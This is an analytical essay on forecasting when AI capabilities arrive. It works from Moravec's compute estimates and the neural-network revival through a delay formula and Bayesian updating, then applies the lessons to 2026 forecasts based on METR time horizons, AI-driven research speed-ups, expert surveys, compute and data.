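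Moravec's date left out the computation needed for training, which made it too early, and the growth of budgets, which made it too late. For GPT-4 the two omissions are about the same size, though he had no way of knowing that they would be. Training GPT-4 would have taken more than 6,000 years on a computer of 10^14 operations a second, which Moravec thought sufficient for a human mind, and six years on the thousandfold larger machine he suggested for training. If OpenAI trained it in about three months, as press reports suggest, its hardware was some 26,000 times as fast as the first machine. OpenAI could use that much hardware because it was willing to pay for it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost at more than $100 million, or over 100,000 times the $1,000 that Moravec had allowed for a computer.

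Moravec's revisions support the same conclusion. Between 1988 and 1998 he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, but his date for a personal computer to match it stayed at about 2030 because the price of computing had started to fall faster. His forecasts from the 1970s used the same kind of reasoning, with a lower estimate and a sponsor willing to spend more. They gave dates in the 1980s and 1990s, but people remember the later dates because those could still prove correct.

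A careful reader in 1988 could still have concluded from these figures that human-level AI was very unlikely in the 1990s, unless someone found a design that needed far less computation than the brain or paid for a machine far beyond a laboratory's budget. Even on Moravec's low estimate and a doubling every year, an ordinary research machine would not have matched a brain before about 2007. The unknown amount of computation needed for training could only make the date later. The brain figures were no help in predicting when networks would recognise photographs.

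## How a correct method can still give a wrong date

To estimate when neural networks would recognise photographs, a forecaster had to know how much computing power and data the task needed, how much of each was available, and how fast those supplies were growing. Forecasters could not learn any of this from the networks' success on smaller tasks.

In a 1963 article quoted in Muehlhauser's study of past AI forecasts, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, judged the promise of simulating nerve cells separately from how soon it would produce results. He called it an important line of research "with a long-range future", but expected few spectacular results within a decade or two without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He pointed out that simulated networks had a few thousand neurons at best, while the human brain was then thought to have about ten billion. Both forecasts held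 up, though he offered no way to estimate how long progress would take.

### Inputs and requirements

An input is anything a method needs in order to work, such as training techniques, computing power or data. The requirement is the amount of an input at which a given capability appears. If input number i reaches its requirement in year t_i, the capability arrives in year

T = max(t_1, t_2, …, t_n),

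which is when the last input is ready. Evidence that the method works settles one condition and leaves the others open. LeCun's digit reader showed in 1989 that backpropagation could train a convolutional network on real images. Photographs still had to wait for ImageNet and for much faster chips.

Forecasters who date each input separately can easily date the capability too early. Suppose a capability needs three inputs, and each has an even chance of being ready within ten years. If they are independent, the chance that all three are ready by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. For an even chance overall, each input would need a 79% chance. Real inputs are connected, since faster computers let researchers test more ideas and make large datasets worth collecting. If the three always became ready together, the overall chance would be 50%, so the true figure is probably between 12.5% and 50%.

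Treating requirements as fixed is a simplification, because inputs can partly replace one another. Cireşan's group used extra computing in place of better units, and Karpathy's shifted images made up for some missing data. Capabilities also improve gradually. A requirement is therefore meaningful only for a given error rate and given amounts of the other inputs.

### From a shortage to a number of years

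If A is the amount of an input available now, R is the requirement, and the supply grows by g orders of magnitude a year, then

delay = log10(R/A) / g.

An input that doubles every two years grows by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, and one that increases fivefold each year grows by 0.70. The table shows the extra delay when a forecaster sets the requirement too low.

| Requirement too low by a factor of | Extra years if the input doubles every two years | Extra years if it grows fivefold a year |
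|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 40 | 8.6 |

The same mistake about the requirement makes the forecast date wrong by nearly five times as much in the slower field. Fast growth makes the date less sensitive to such mistakes, as long as the growth lasts.

Whether computing power can keep growing fivefold a year depends on the source of the growth. If chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, it grows 1.4-fold a year, and budgets have to grow 3.5-fold a year to supply the rest. At that rate, a project that starts at $1 million would cost about $50 billion by the time it had closed a millionfold gap in computing power.

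Suppose the sponsors stop raising the budget after four years. By then computing has grown 625-fold, leaving a 1,600-fold gap that would take better chips alone another 21 years to close. The total delay is 25 years instead of 8.6. If growth fades gradually instead of dropping suddenly, the capability may never arrive. An input that grows fivefold in the first year, and gains 15% fewer orders of magnitude in each year after that, never grows more than about 46,000-fold in total. A method that needs a millionfold increase in that input would never get it, even if the method were correct.

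Mistakes about how quickly computers will get faster matter as much as mistakes about how fast they need to be. Suppose a forecaster in 1989 had known that recognising photographs as well as AlexNet would take a machine four million times as fast as LeCun's workstation. Waltz's rate, a factor of ten every five years, would have given 2022, ten years too late. The DARPA panels' projection of a 100,000-fold gain in five or six years would have given 1996, sixteen years too early. The 35-fold advantage of graphics chips, which no trend in ordinary processors included, accounts for nearly eight of the ten years by which Waltz's rate missed.

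Better algorithms can also reduce the computing a method requires while the supply grows, so the gap closes at the sum of the two rates. After 2012, the computing needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, or 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. With hardware also improving by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, a millionfold gap would close in 16 years instead of 40.

A missing idea, though, has no growth rate to put into the formula. Muehlhauser also records that in 1977 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, told a reporter that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs. McCarthy wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and thought it would take between five and 500 years. He was joking about the quantities, but the range was a fair answer for someone who thought ideas were the scarce input. Moravec could name a year because he thought the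 scarce input was computing.

### Was it the same method?

Someone could object that backpropagation as it existed in 1986 never became dominant. AlexNet used rectified linear units and dropout, and the Transformer behind current language models was unknown in 1986. On this view, the enthusiasts backed a precursor of the method that succeeded and can't take credit for what was later developed from it.

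Whether the method was correct depends on what the 1980s researchers were claiming. If they claimed that sigmoid units and squared error would be enough for very deep networks, that looks false, given Glorot and Bengio's experiments. But engineers still train networks by following the gradient through every layer, as Rumelhart and colleagues did, and Cireşan set a record on digits without any of the later units. We can therefore fairly take "the method" to mean gradient training of layered networks, and count the later techniques as an input that was partly missing.

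Defining the method too broadly is risky. A claim that neural networks will eventually succeed, with any units, wiring and training procedure, can hardly fail, so it deserves little credit when it comes true. Broad claims also cause trouble for people who grade old forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) describes a 1964 prediction that soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984. The bazooka had fitted that description since 1942, so the analysts assumed they were misreading the forecast.

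If the objection is right and the 1986 version needed ideas that nobody had yet, the enthusiasts had even less basis for a date than if they had been waiting only for better computers.

### What a stalled decade proves

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. For two rival explanations,

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the first is true) / P(evidence if the second is true).

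A method that has stalled for ten years may be wrong, or it may be right but still missing its inputs. Suppose a wrong method would stall with a probability of, say, 0.95, and a right method with missing inputs would stall with a probability of 0.90, since it is only slightly more likely to succeed through a lucky shortcut. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.06, so someone who started at even odds should now think the method is wrong with a probability of about 51%. The stall barely helps to choose between the two explanations because it was likely under both.

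The same stall is much stronger evidence against a method once it has enough computing and data. If a right method with both had only a 20% chance of stalling for a decade, the ratio is 4.75 and the probability that the method is wrong rises from 50% to 83%. The failure of neural networks on photographs in the 1990s was therefore weak evidence against them, because computing and data were both far too scarce. A similar failure in 2012, with ImageNet and fast graphics chips, would have been a good reason to give up on them.

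This reasoning is easy to abuse, because the backers of any failed method can say that its inputs are still missing. The claim is more credible if they name the required inputs beforehand. Hinton's lists of what had been missing date from 2012 and 2015, when computers could already come close to supplying it. Simard and colleagues had better evidence in 2003, when their results were still improving with more computing and data. There is less reason to wait for a method whose results don't improve as its inputs grow.

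Other promising methods stalled and did not recover, but they attract less interest than neural networks, which did. The starting odds should take those failures into account. If only one stalled method in ten eventually succeeds, an observer should start at 10%, and by the figures above a stalled decade lowers that to 9.5%. A stall should therefore barely change the estimate, however low it was, and a long record of disappointment is no reason to think a method is due for success.

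In the late 1980s, expert systems were in wider commercial use than neural networks. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, by 1986 the expert system R1, which configured computer orders, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year, and by 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. In 1988 the DARPA study could find only four neural network applications in use. An investor who judged by commercial results would have chosen expert systems, whose market soon collapsed.

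The delay formula suggests one reason for the difference. An expert system needs rules that people write by hand, and the supply of rule-writers barely grows. With g close to zero, even a modest shortage lasts a very long time. Neural networks needed transistors and pictures, which other industries and the public were producing in growing numbers for other purposes.

A method can also fail because the computation it needs grows too fast with the size of the task. Programs that search through possible sequences of actions have this problem. With ten options at every step, each further step multiplies the work by ten. If computers double in speed every two years, the program gains one step every 6.6 years, and a millionfold improvement gets it only six steps further. A 1982 Fortune article, which Muehlhauser also quotes, gave this combinatorial explosion as the usual reason AI demonstrations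 had led nowhere. Minsky and Papert suspected that neural networks had a similar problem. They turned out to be wrong about photographs, but nobody could have ruled out the problem from the networks of 1988.

### What a small demonstration proves

The underlying mistake, which the Fortune article called the "first-step fallacy", is to assume that a simple program that works will lead to a useful thinking machine. Bayes' rule shows which part of that assumption is reasonable.

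Suppose an observer in 1987 gives a 50% chance that neural networks are the wrong method for recognising photographs, 25% that they are right and will succeed within ten years, and 25% that they are right but need longer. The observer then hears NETtalk. A right method would have a 90% chance of producing such a demonstration whether the big success is near or far, because a small network needs only small inputs. A wrong method might have a 30% chance. Ten years later, the networks still can't recognise photographs. The chance of that outcome is 95% if the method is wrong, 90% if it is right but needs longer, and 10% under the "within ten years" view, which allows for a forecaster who was roughly right but missed by a year or two.

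| | At first | After the demonstration | After ten years without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong method | 50% | 25% | 39% |
| Right, within ten years | 25% | 37.5% | 6% |
| Right, but later | 25% | 37.5% | 55% |

The demonstration raises the probability that the method works from 50% to 75%. It also raises the chance of success within ten years, but only because the method is now more likely to work at all. If the method does work, success within ten years and success later are still equally likely. The lecture therefore gave an investor reason to be more hopeful, but no reason to think the remaining wait was short.

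After the missed deadline, the early date becomes very unlikely, but the probability that the method is correct falls only from 75% to 61%, still higher than before the demonstration. It would fall further for an observer who had been more confident in the early date. All these probabilities are invented, and a sceptic could reasonably choose others, such as a 70% chance that a wrong method would read English aloud. The demonstration is evidence about the date only if it was more likely on one timetable than on another.

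A demonstration can help predict the date if it includes a measurement of how results improve with more data or computing. Sejnowski and Rosenberg provided one when they plotted errors against training words. When error falls in proportion to computing raised to the power −α, halving the error takes 1/α doublings of computing. Thompson and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.11 to ImageNet networks, which implies nine doublings, or 18 years if computing doubles every two years. An exponent of 0.08 implies 25 years. A forecaster would have needed measurements over a wide range of network sizes to tell these exponents apart, and researchers in 1987 had only small networks to measure.

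### How often technologies arrive on time

The neural network revival is a single case, and people study it because they know how it ended. Hindsight also makes the inputs look obvious. Muehlhauser admits to a similar problem with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI. He found it impressive, but says he will never know how it would have read without knowledge of the next fifty years. The delay formula and Bayes' rule hold whether or not neural networks succeeded, but they don't show how often forecasts based on sound ideas get the date wrong. Measuring that requires a large set of forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out.

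*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade these forecasts. Two of the five grades were for forecasts that were simply wrong, and a separate grade, "Not Yet", was for those that might still come true. About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser reads this as an expectation that nearly all of them would come true, and concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

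The futurist Andy Hines later graded the same list and found that 49% of its items had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close. A prediction that neural networks would recognize photographs by 2010 would have belonged roughly in the second group.

Mullins calls a forecast "realized" if the event has occurred at all. The stricter label, "successful", requires the event to occur within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast can be up to three years early or late. A forecaster in 1986 would have had to name a year between 2006 and 2023 to predict AlexNet's 2012 result successfully. A forecast of 1996 would have been realized but not successful.

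*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, by Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), is the main study of technology forecasts to use the 30% rule. It used about 300 forecasts, according to Mullins, a coauthor. Forecasts for the next ten years succeeded 38–39% of the time and longer ones only 14%, as Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. Fye and colleagues also found that experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, while forecasts based on quantitative methods had the most accurate dates. The neural network revival fits the first finding well. It fits the second less well, because the quantitative forecasts of the time, based on the brain's computing power, gave dates spread over 52 years.

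Mullins's follow-up covers 435 forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects from population to space travel, taken from 16 documents. Only 152 (35%) were successful.

| How the forecast was made | Forecasts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a quantitative trend | 80 | 48% |
| Judging a trend qualitatively | 37 | 41% |
| Computer or economic models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

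The gap between the first and last rows is weaker support for extending trends than it looks, because the subject of the forecasts may explain as much of the gap as the method does. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single RAND study of 1964, and almost half the successes from quantitative trends came from one United Nations document on urban and rural population. Populations change slowly, and a forecaster can extend their growth without guessing a requirement. The two studies also found different success rates. With the same 30% rule, Mullins found that 37% of long-range technology forecasts succeeded, against 14% in the earlier work. Such rates evidently depend a lot on which documents the analysts choose.

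In both studies, forecasters were as likely to be too late as too early, but the true balance probably leans towards too early. Analysts can calculate a timing error only for an event that has happened. In 2005, for example, they could not have calculated one for a forecast that photograph recognition would arrive in 1995, because it still had not arrived. Forecasts that are far too early are the most likely to be left out of the calculation in this way.

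Kott and Perconti report much better results. They took 81 forecasts for the year 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists grade them. A technology counted as available if someone had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. When Kott and Perconti asked only whether each forecast pointed to a research direction that had advanced and was still active, 72 of the 81 (89%) did.

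The second question is close to a method claim, and more forecasts passed it, as one would expect. But it is an easy test, and the people applying it ran the Army's research laboratory. The score of 0.76 also isn't comparable with Fye and colleagues' 14%. A forecast that something will exist by 2020 is correct even if it appeared in 2000, but it would fail under the 30% rule. Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that they did not look for technologies that arrived without being predicted.

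Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, doubts that we can learn much from any of these studies. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there is usually no simple rival method to compare their forecasts with, so a high score may only mean that the forecasts were easy. He found the comparison with random guessing in Mullins's study unconvincing, even though he had commissioned the study.

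In three studies, forecasts about computing and information technology were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Albright's experts judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, against 50% or less in every other field. Albright attributes this to trends people could already see in 1967, when capability was rising steadily and cost was falling. Kott and Perconti found average scores of 0.87 for forecasts about military technologies that handle information and 0.65 for those with physical effects. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate, though they could not tell why from their data.

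The forecasts that did best in Albright's study included the pervasive use of computers in business and cheap worldwide communication. Both follow fairly directly from cheaper hardware, because companies already knew how to use computers and were waiting for the price to fall. Forecasts of machine intelligence were different. The 1964 RAND study predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but nobody in 1964 could have said how much computing such a machine would need. Muehlhauser uses the prediction as an example of a forecast too vague to grade.

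## What the precedent implies for forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters in 2026, like those in 1964 and 1988, are trying to predict when AI will gain a capability without knowing how much computing power, data or new technique it requires. They have far better measurements of current systems, though. Most forecasts now extrapolate either the length of the tasks AI can complete or the amount by which AI speeds up its own developers, while a few rely on the growth of computing power or on expert opinion. Their dates for something like human-level AI range from 2027 to about 2050.

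### Extending the length of tasks

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are language models that can use a computer and work through many steps. For each agent it fits a curve of the form

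P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time a person needs, β sets the steepness, and σ is the same sigmoid that the networks of the 1980s used. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task the agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that h measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

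*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the estimate in January with more long tasks. The doubling time was still 196 days for the whole period, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The best model it measured, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, would take about five more doublings, so each rate implies a different date.

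| Trend measured since | Doubling time | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

The choice of starting year moves the date by 17 months. Errors in measuring a single model matter less. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a range equal to about six months of progress at the fastest rate. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%, or about one month of progress.

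The measurements became less reliable as the models improved. METR estimates the task length at which an agent fails half the time, so it needs tasks that the agent fails, and it was running out of them. Only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had human timings, and the rest relied on estimates. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May METR added a notice that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

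*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. On the trend since 2019, the horizon would have been about 14 hours by then, not 40. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ and the 40-hour figure is second-hand, but a forecaster who had relied on the longest record, normally the prudent choice, would have been too low by a factor of nearly three.

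*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) extends the same trend. It puts the doubling time at roughly four months and says that, if the trend holds, AI could in 2027 be capable of tasks that take a person weeks. The forecast is about task length and doesn't cover what such an AI could do in an ordinary job.

### Horizons on real work

*Research acceleration*, an OpenAI update from November 2026, allows a comparison with real work because it estimates how often the company's coding agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help. Putting the success rates for two ranges of task length into METR's formula gives a horizon for each month. The last two rows of the table show these horizons, calculated with task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale.

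| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A horizon of 2.2 hours is about one-eighteenth of a work week. It grew quickly, doubling about every five months, but the horizon for 80% success hardly grew because the agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the fitted curve. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and every implied horizon except October's 2.2 hours is shorter than any of the tasks OpenAI reported.

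The calculation helps explain a dispute. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real research are far shorter than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is widening. His evidence on growth uses an 80% success rate. At 50%, OpenAI's figures look much closer to METR's trend, though far below its level. The 80% rate is more relevant to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, and the 50% rate to someone who can easily discard failures. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. If they handed over harder work in October, the real improvement was larger than the figures show.

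METR never claimed that its tasks resembled ordinary work. They are self-contained, a computer can check the results, and the people who set the timings start without background knowledge. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new hire two hours, and it might take an experienced colleague much less. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human timings come from a small and biased sample. That seems too strong, since an unrealistic test can still track improvement, and OpenAI's figures show improvement on real tasks over the same months. But his criticism is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a one-month horizon could do a month of someone's job.

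In November METR also tested models on work that needs judgement. It asked them to design evaluations for its researchers, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Extending the speed-up of AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, revised its dates three times in 2026 and changed its method. Its April report, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), used METR's time horizons to forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, which it defines as AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

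Part of that change came from Kokotajlo lowering his requirement for an Automated Coder from an 80% horizon of three years to one of one year, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his assumed doubling time of four months, this threefold reduction brings the date forward by about six months, perhaps a third of the total change. He had measurements of the growth rate but set the requirement using only his own judgement.

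By August the group no longer trusted the requirement, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). They now preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the excess over 1 is 0.5, and the method assumes that this excess keeps doubling until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. They also extrapolated revenue in a similar way. Uplift is closer than task length to what the definition describes, but someone still has to decide how much uplift is enough to meet it.

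The third revision followed an investigation inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI use by itself would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

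That figure surprised forecasters who already expected fast progress. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

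They checked the forecast with several methods. Extending the recent pace of progress gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out gave late 2027, and extending the speed-up that staff report gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Most of these methods start from the same year of acceleration at the same company, so their agreement supports the forecast less than it seems to.

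METR's evidence also has gaps. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take the conclusion partly on trust. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. OpenAI's figures show a smaller change, an increase of 17%. According to the iXBT article, progress on OpenAI's version of the index has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods and models differ, and METR counted unreleased models, but a doubling at Anthropic doesn't establish a doubling across the industry.

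Other readers of the METR report changed their forecasts less than the AI Futures Project did. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people are treating a real possibility as the expected outcome.

### Asking experts

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its demanding definition requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for the strong forecasters.

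Readers can easily overlook that the 2050 date is conditional on arrival. If the chance of arrival is 80%, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance of arrival by 2050 is about 40%, so the date with even odds is later than 2050. The 40% is approximate, because the median probability and the median date may come from different people.

| Forecast | What it extends | Milestone | Date | Condition |
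|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | task length | tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | the trend holds |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | task length | Automated Coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) | a one-year horizon is enough |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI-driven speed-up | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely 2027 | no substantial slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | expert opinion | beats top professionals in all non-physical work | 2050 | arrives before 2100 |

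Much of the 23-year spread comes from the forecasts using different milestones. An AI could replace a laboratory's programmers without being better than most lawyers, teachers and managers at everything they do. The forecasters also disagree about how quickly the first milestone would lead to the second, which depends on whether the inputs keep growing.

### Computing power

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. This rate would have surprised a forecaster in 1988. Most of the growth comes from increased spending, since better chips contribute only about a 1.4-fold increase a year.

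Money will probably limit this growth before physics does. Training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million in 2023. If compute kept growing at Epoch's rate and chips kept improving 1.4-fold a year, the largest training run of 2030 would cost between about $150 billion and $700 billion. Electricity and chip production also limit growth. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI judged these the tightest constraints, but thought a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Large data centres also take longer to plan and build than small ones, and Epoch's Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in 2025 that this alone would slow the growth.

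Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's trend. They assume that the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms A:

Y = F(AC).

Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute E, and become harder to find as A rises:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so algorithms settle at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the total, then

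growth of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon. With their estimates, γ = 0.454 and λ/β = 0.95, ten times as much compute gives a horizon almost eight times as long.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but use the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after a correction for how the developers had divided compute between network size and text. The line flattened slightly at the top. They call the test consistent with the theory but not decisive.

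OpenAI's spending projections, reported in 2025, implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because that milestone comes later and more of the time before it falls in the period of slower growth. If the flattening in their data is real, even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

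Events have since contradicted part of this model. A one-week horizon seems to have arrived in 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, a one-month horizon would follow in spring 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. In the model, the horizon's growth can speed up only if compute grows faster, but METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. The researchers left out AI doing research, and had warned that their results hold only while compute, not labour, limits the discovery of algorithms. The calculation is still useful for milestones after 2028, or if the speed-up from AI turns out smaller than METR thinks.

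### Data

*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and projected that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of that stock. Under the usual rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training text, the amount of text grows with the square root of compute. If compute quadruples each year, the text doubles each year, and a training run would need the whole stock a little over four years after 2024.

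The main substitute is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. It needs tasks and a way to check answers, but no human examples. TD-Gammon learned this way in the early 1990s, with the rules of backgammon determining who won each game. Today, developers can check a model's answers by running its programs or verifying its proofs, and Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics.

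Neural networks succeeded at backgammon long before they succeeded with photographs, and that order is a useful guide here. In 2026 AI does best where a computer can check the result and worst at choosing a research direction or designing a useful evaluation. If an expert needs six months to learn whether a research idea was good, that expert can provide two verdicts a year. Cheap compute does little to increase that number unless models learn good judgement from tasks with quick answers and apply it to slow ones. They plausibly do this sometimes, but METR's November tests suggest that it has not yet gone far.

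### Is a technique missing?

LeCun, whose digit reader was among the method's first successes, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. One of his usual arguments is that by the age of four, a child has been awake for some 16,000 hours and has received about 10^14 bytes through the optic nerves, roughly as much as the largest language models get from all their text. He concludes that machines have to learn how the world works mainly from video and other sensory input, with a different training objective.

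The comparison supports the view that people learn differently from machines, but it is weaker evidence that machines must learn as people do. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to connectionism had the same limitation, since a system that models the human mind poorly can still do useful work. LeCun's argument is strongest for robots and weakest for software, where text records most of the relevant information.

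Karpathy said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that current models lack continual learning, so you can't just tell them something and expect them to remember it. A model can use whatever is in the conversation or in a file of notes, but its weights don't change after training ends, whereas an employee gets better at a job over months. He expected fixing this and other shortcomings to take about a decade.

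METR's main test would hardly detect such a gap, because it compares AI with people who are also new to the task. A model that never improved with experience on the job could still achieve a very long time horizon. OpenAI's real tasks depend more on experience with the company's code, which may be one reason time horizons on them are so much shorter. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. A lack of accumulated knowledge could explain the difference, but so could several other factors.

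The argument that present methods suffice is that progress has not slowed so far. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, METR had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the investigation. Developers may also work around a missing technique, as Cireşan's group did when it used a faster chip to get around vanishing gradients. Longer conversations, better notes and frequent retraining already do part of what continual learning would do.

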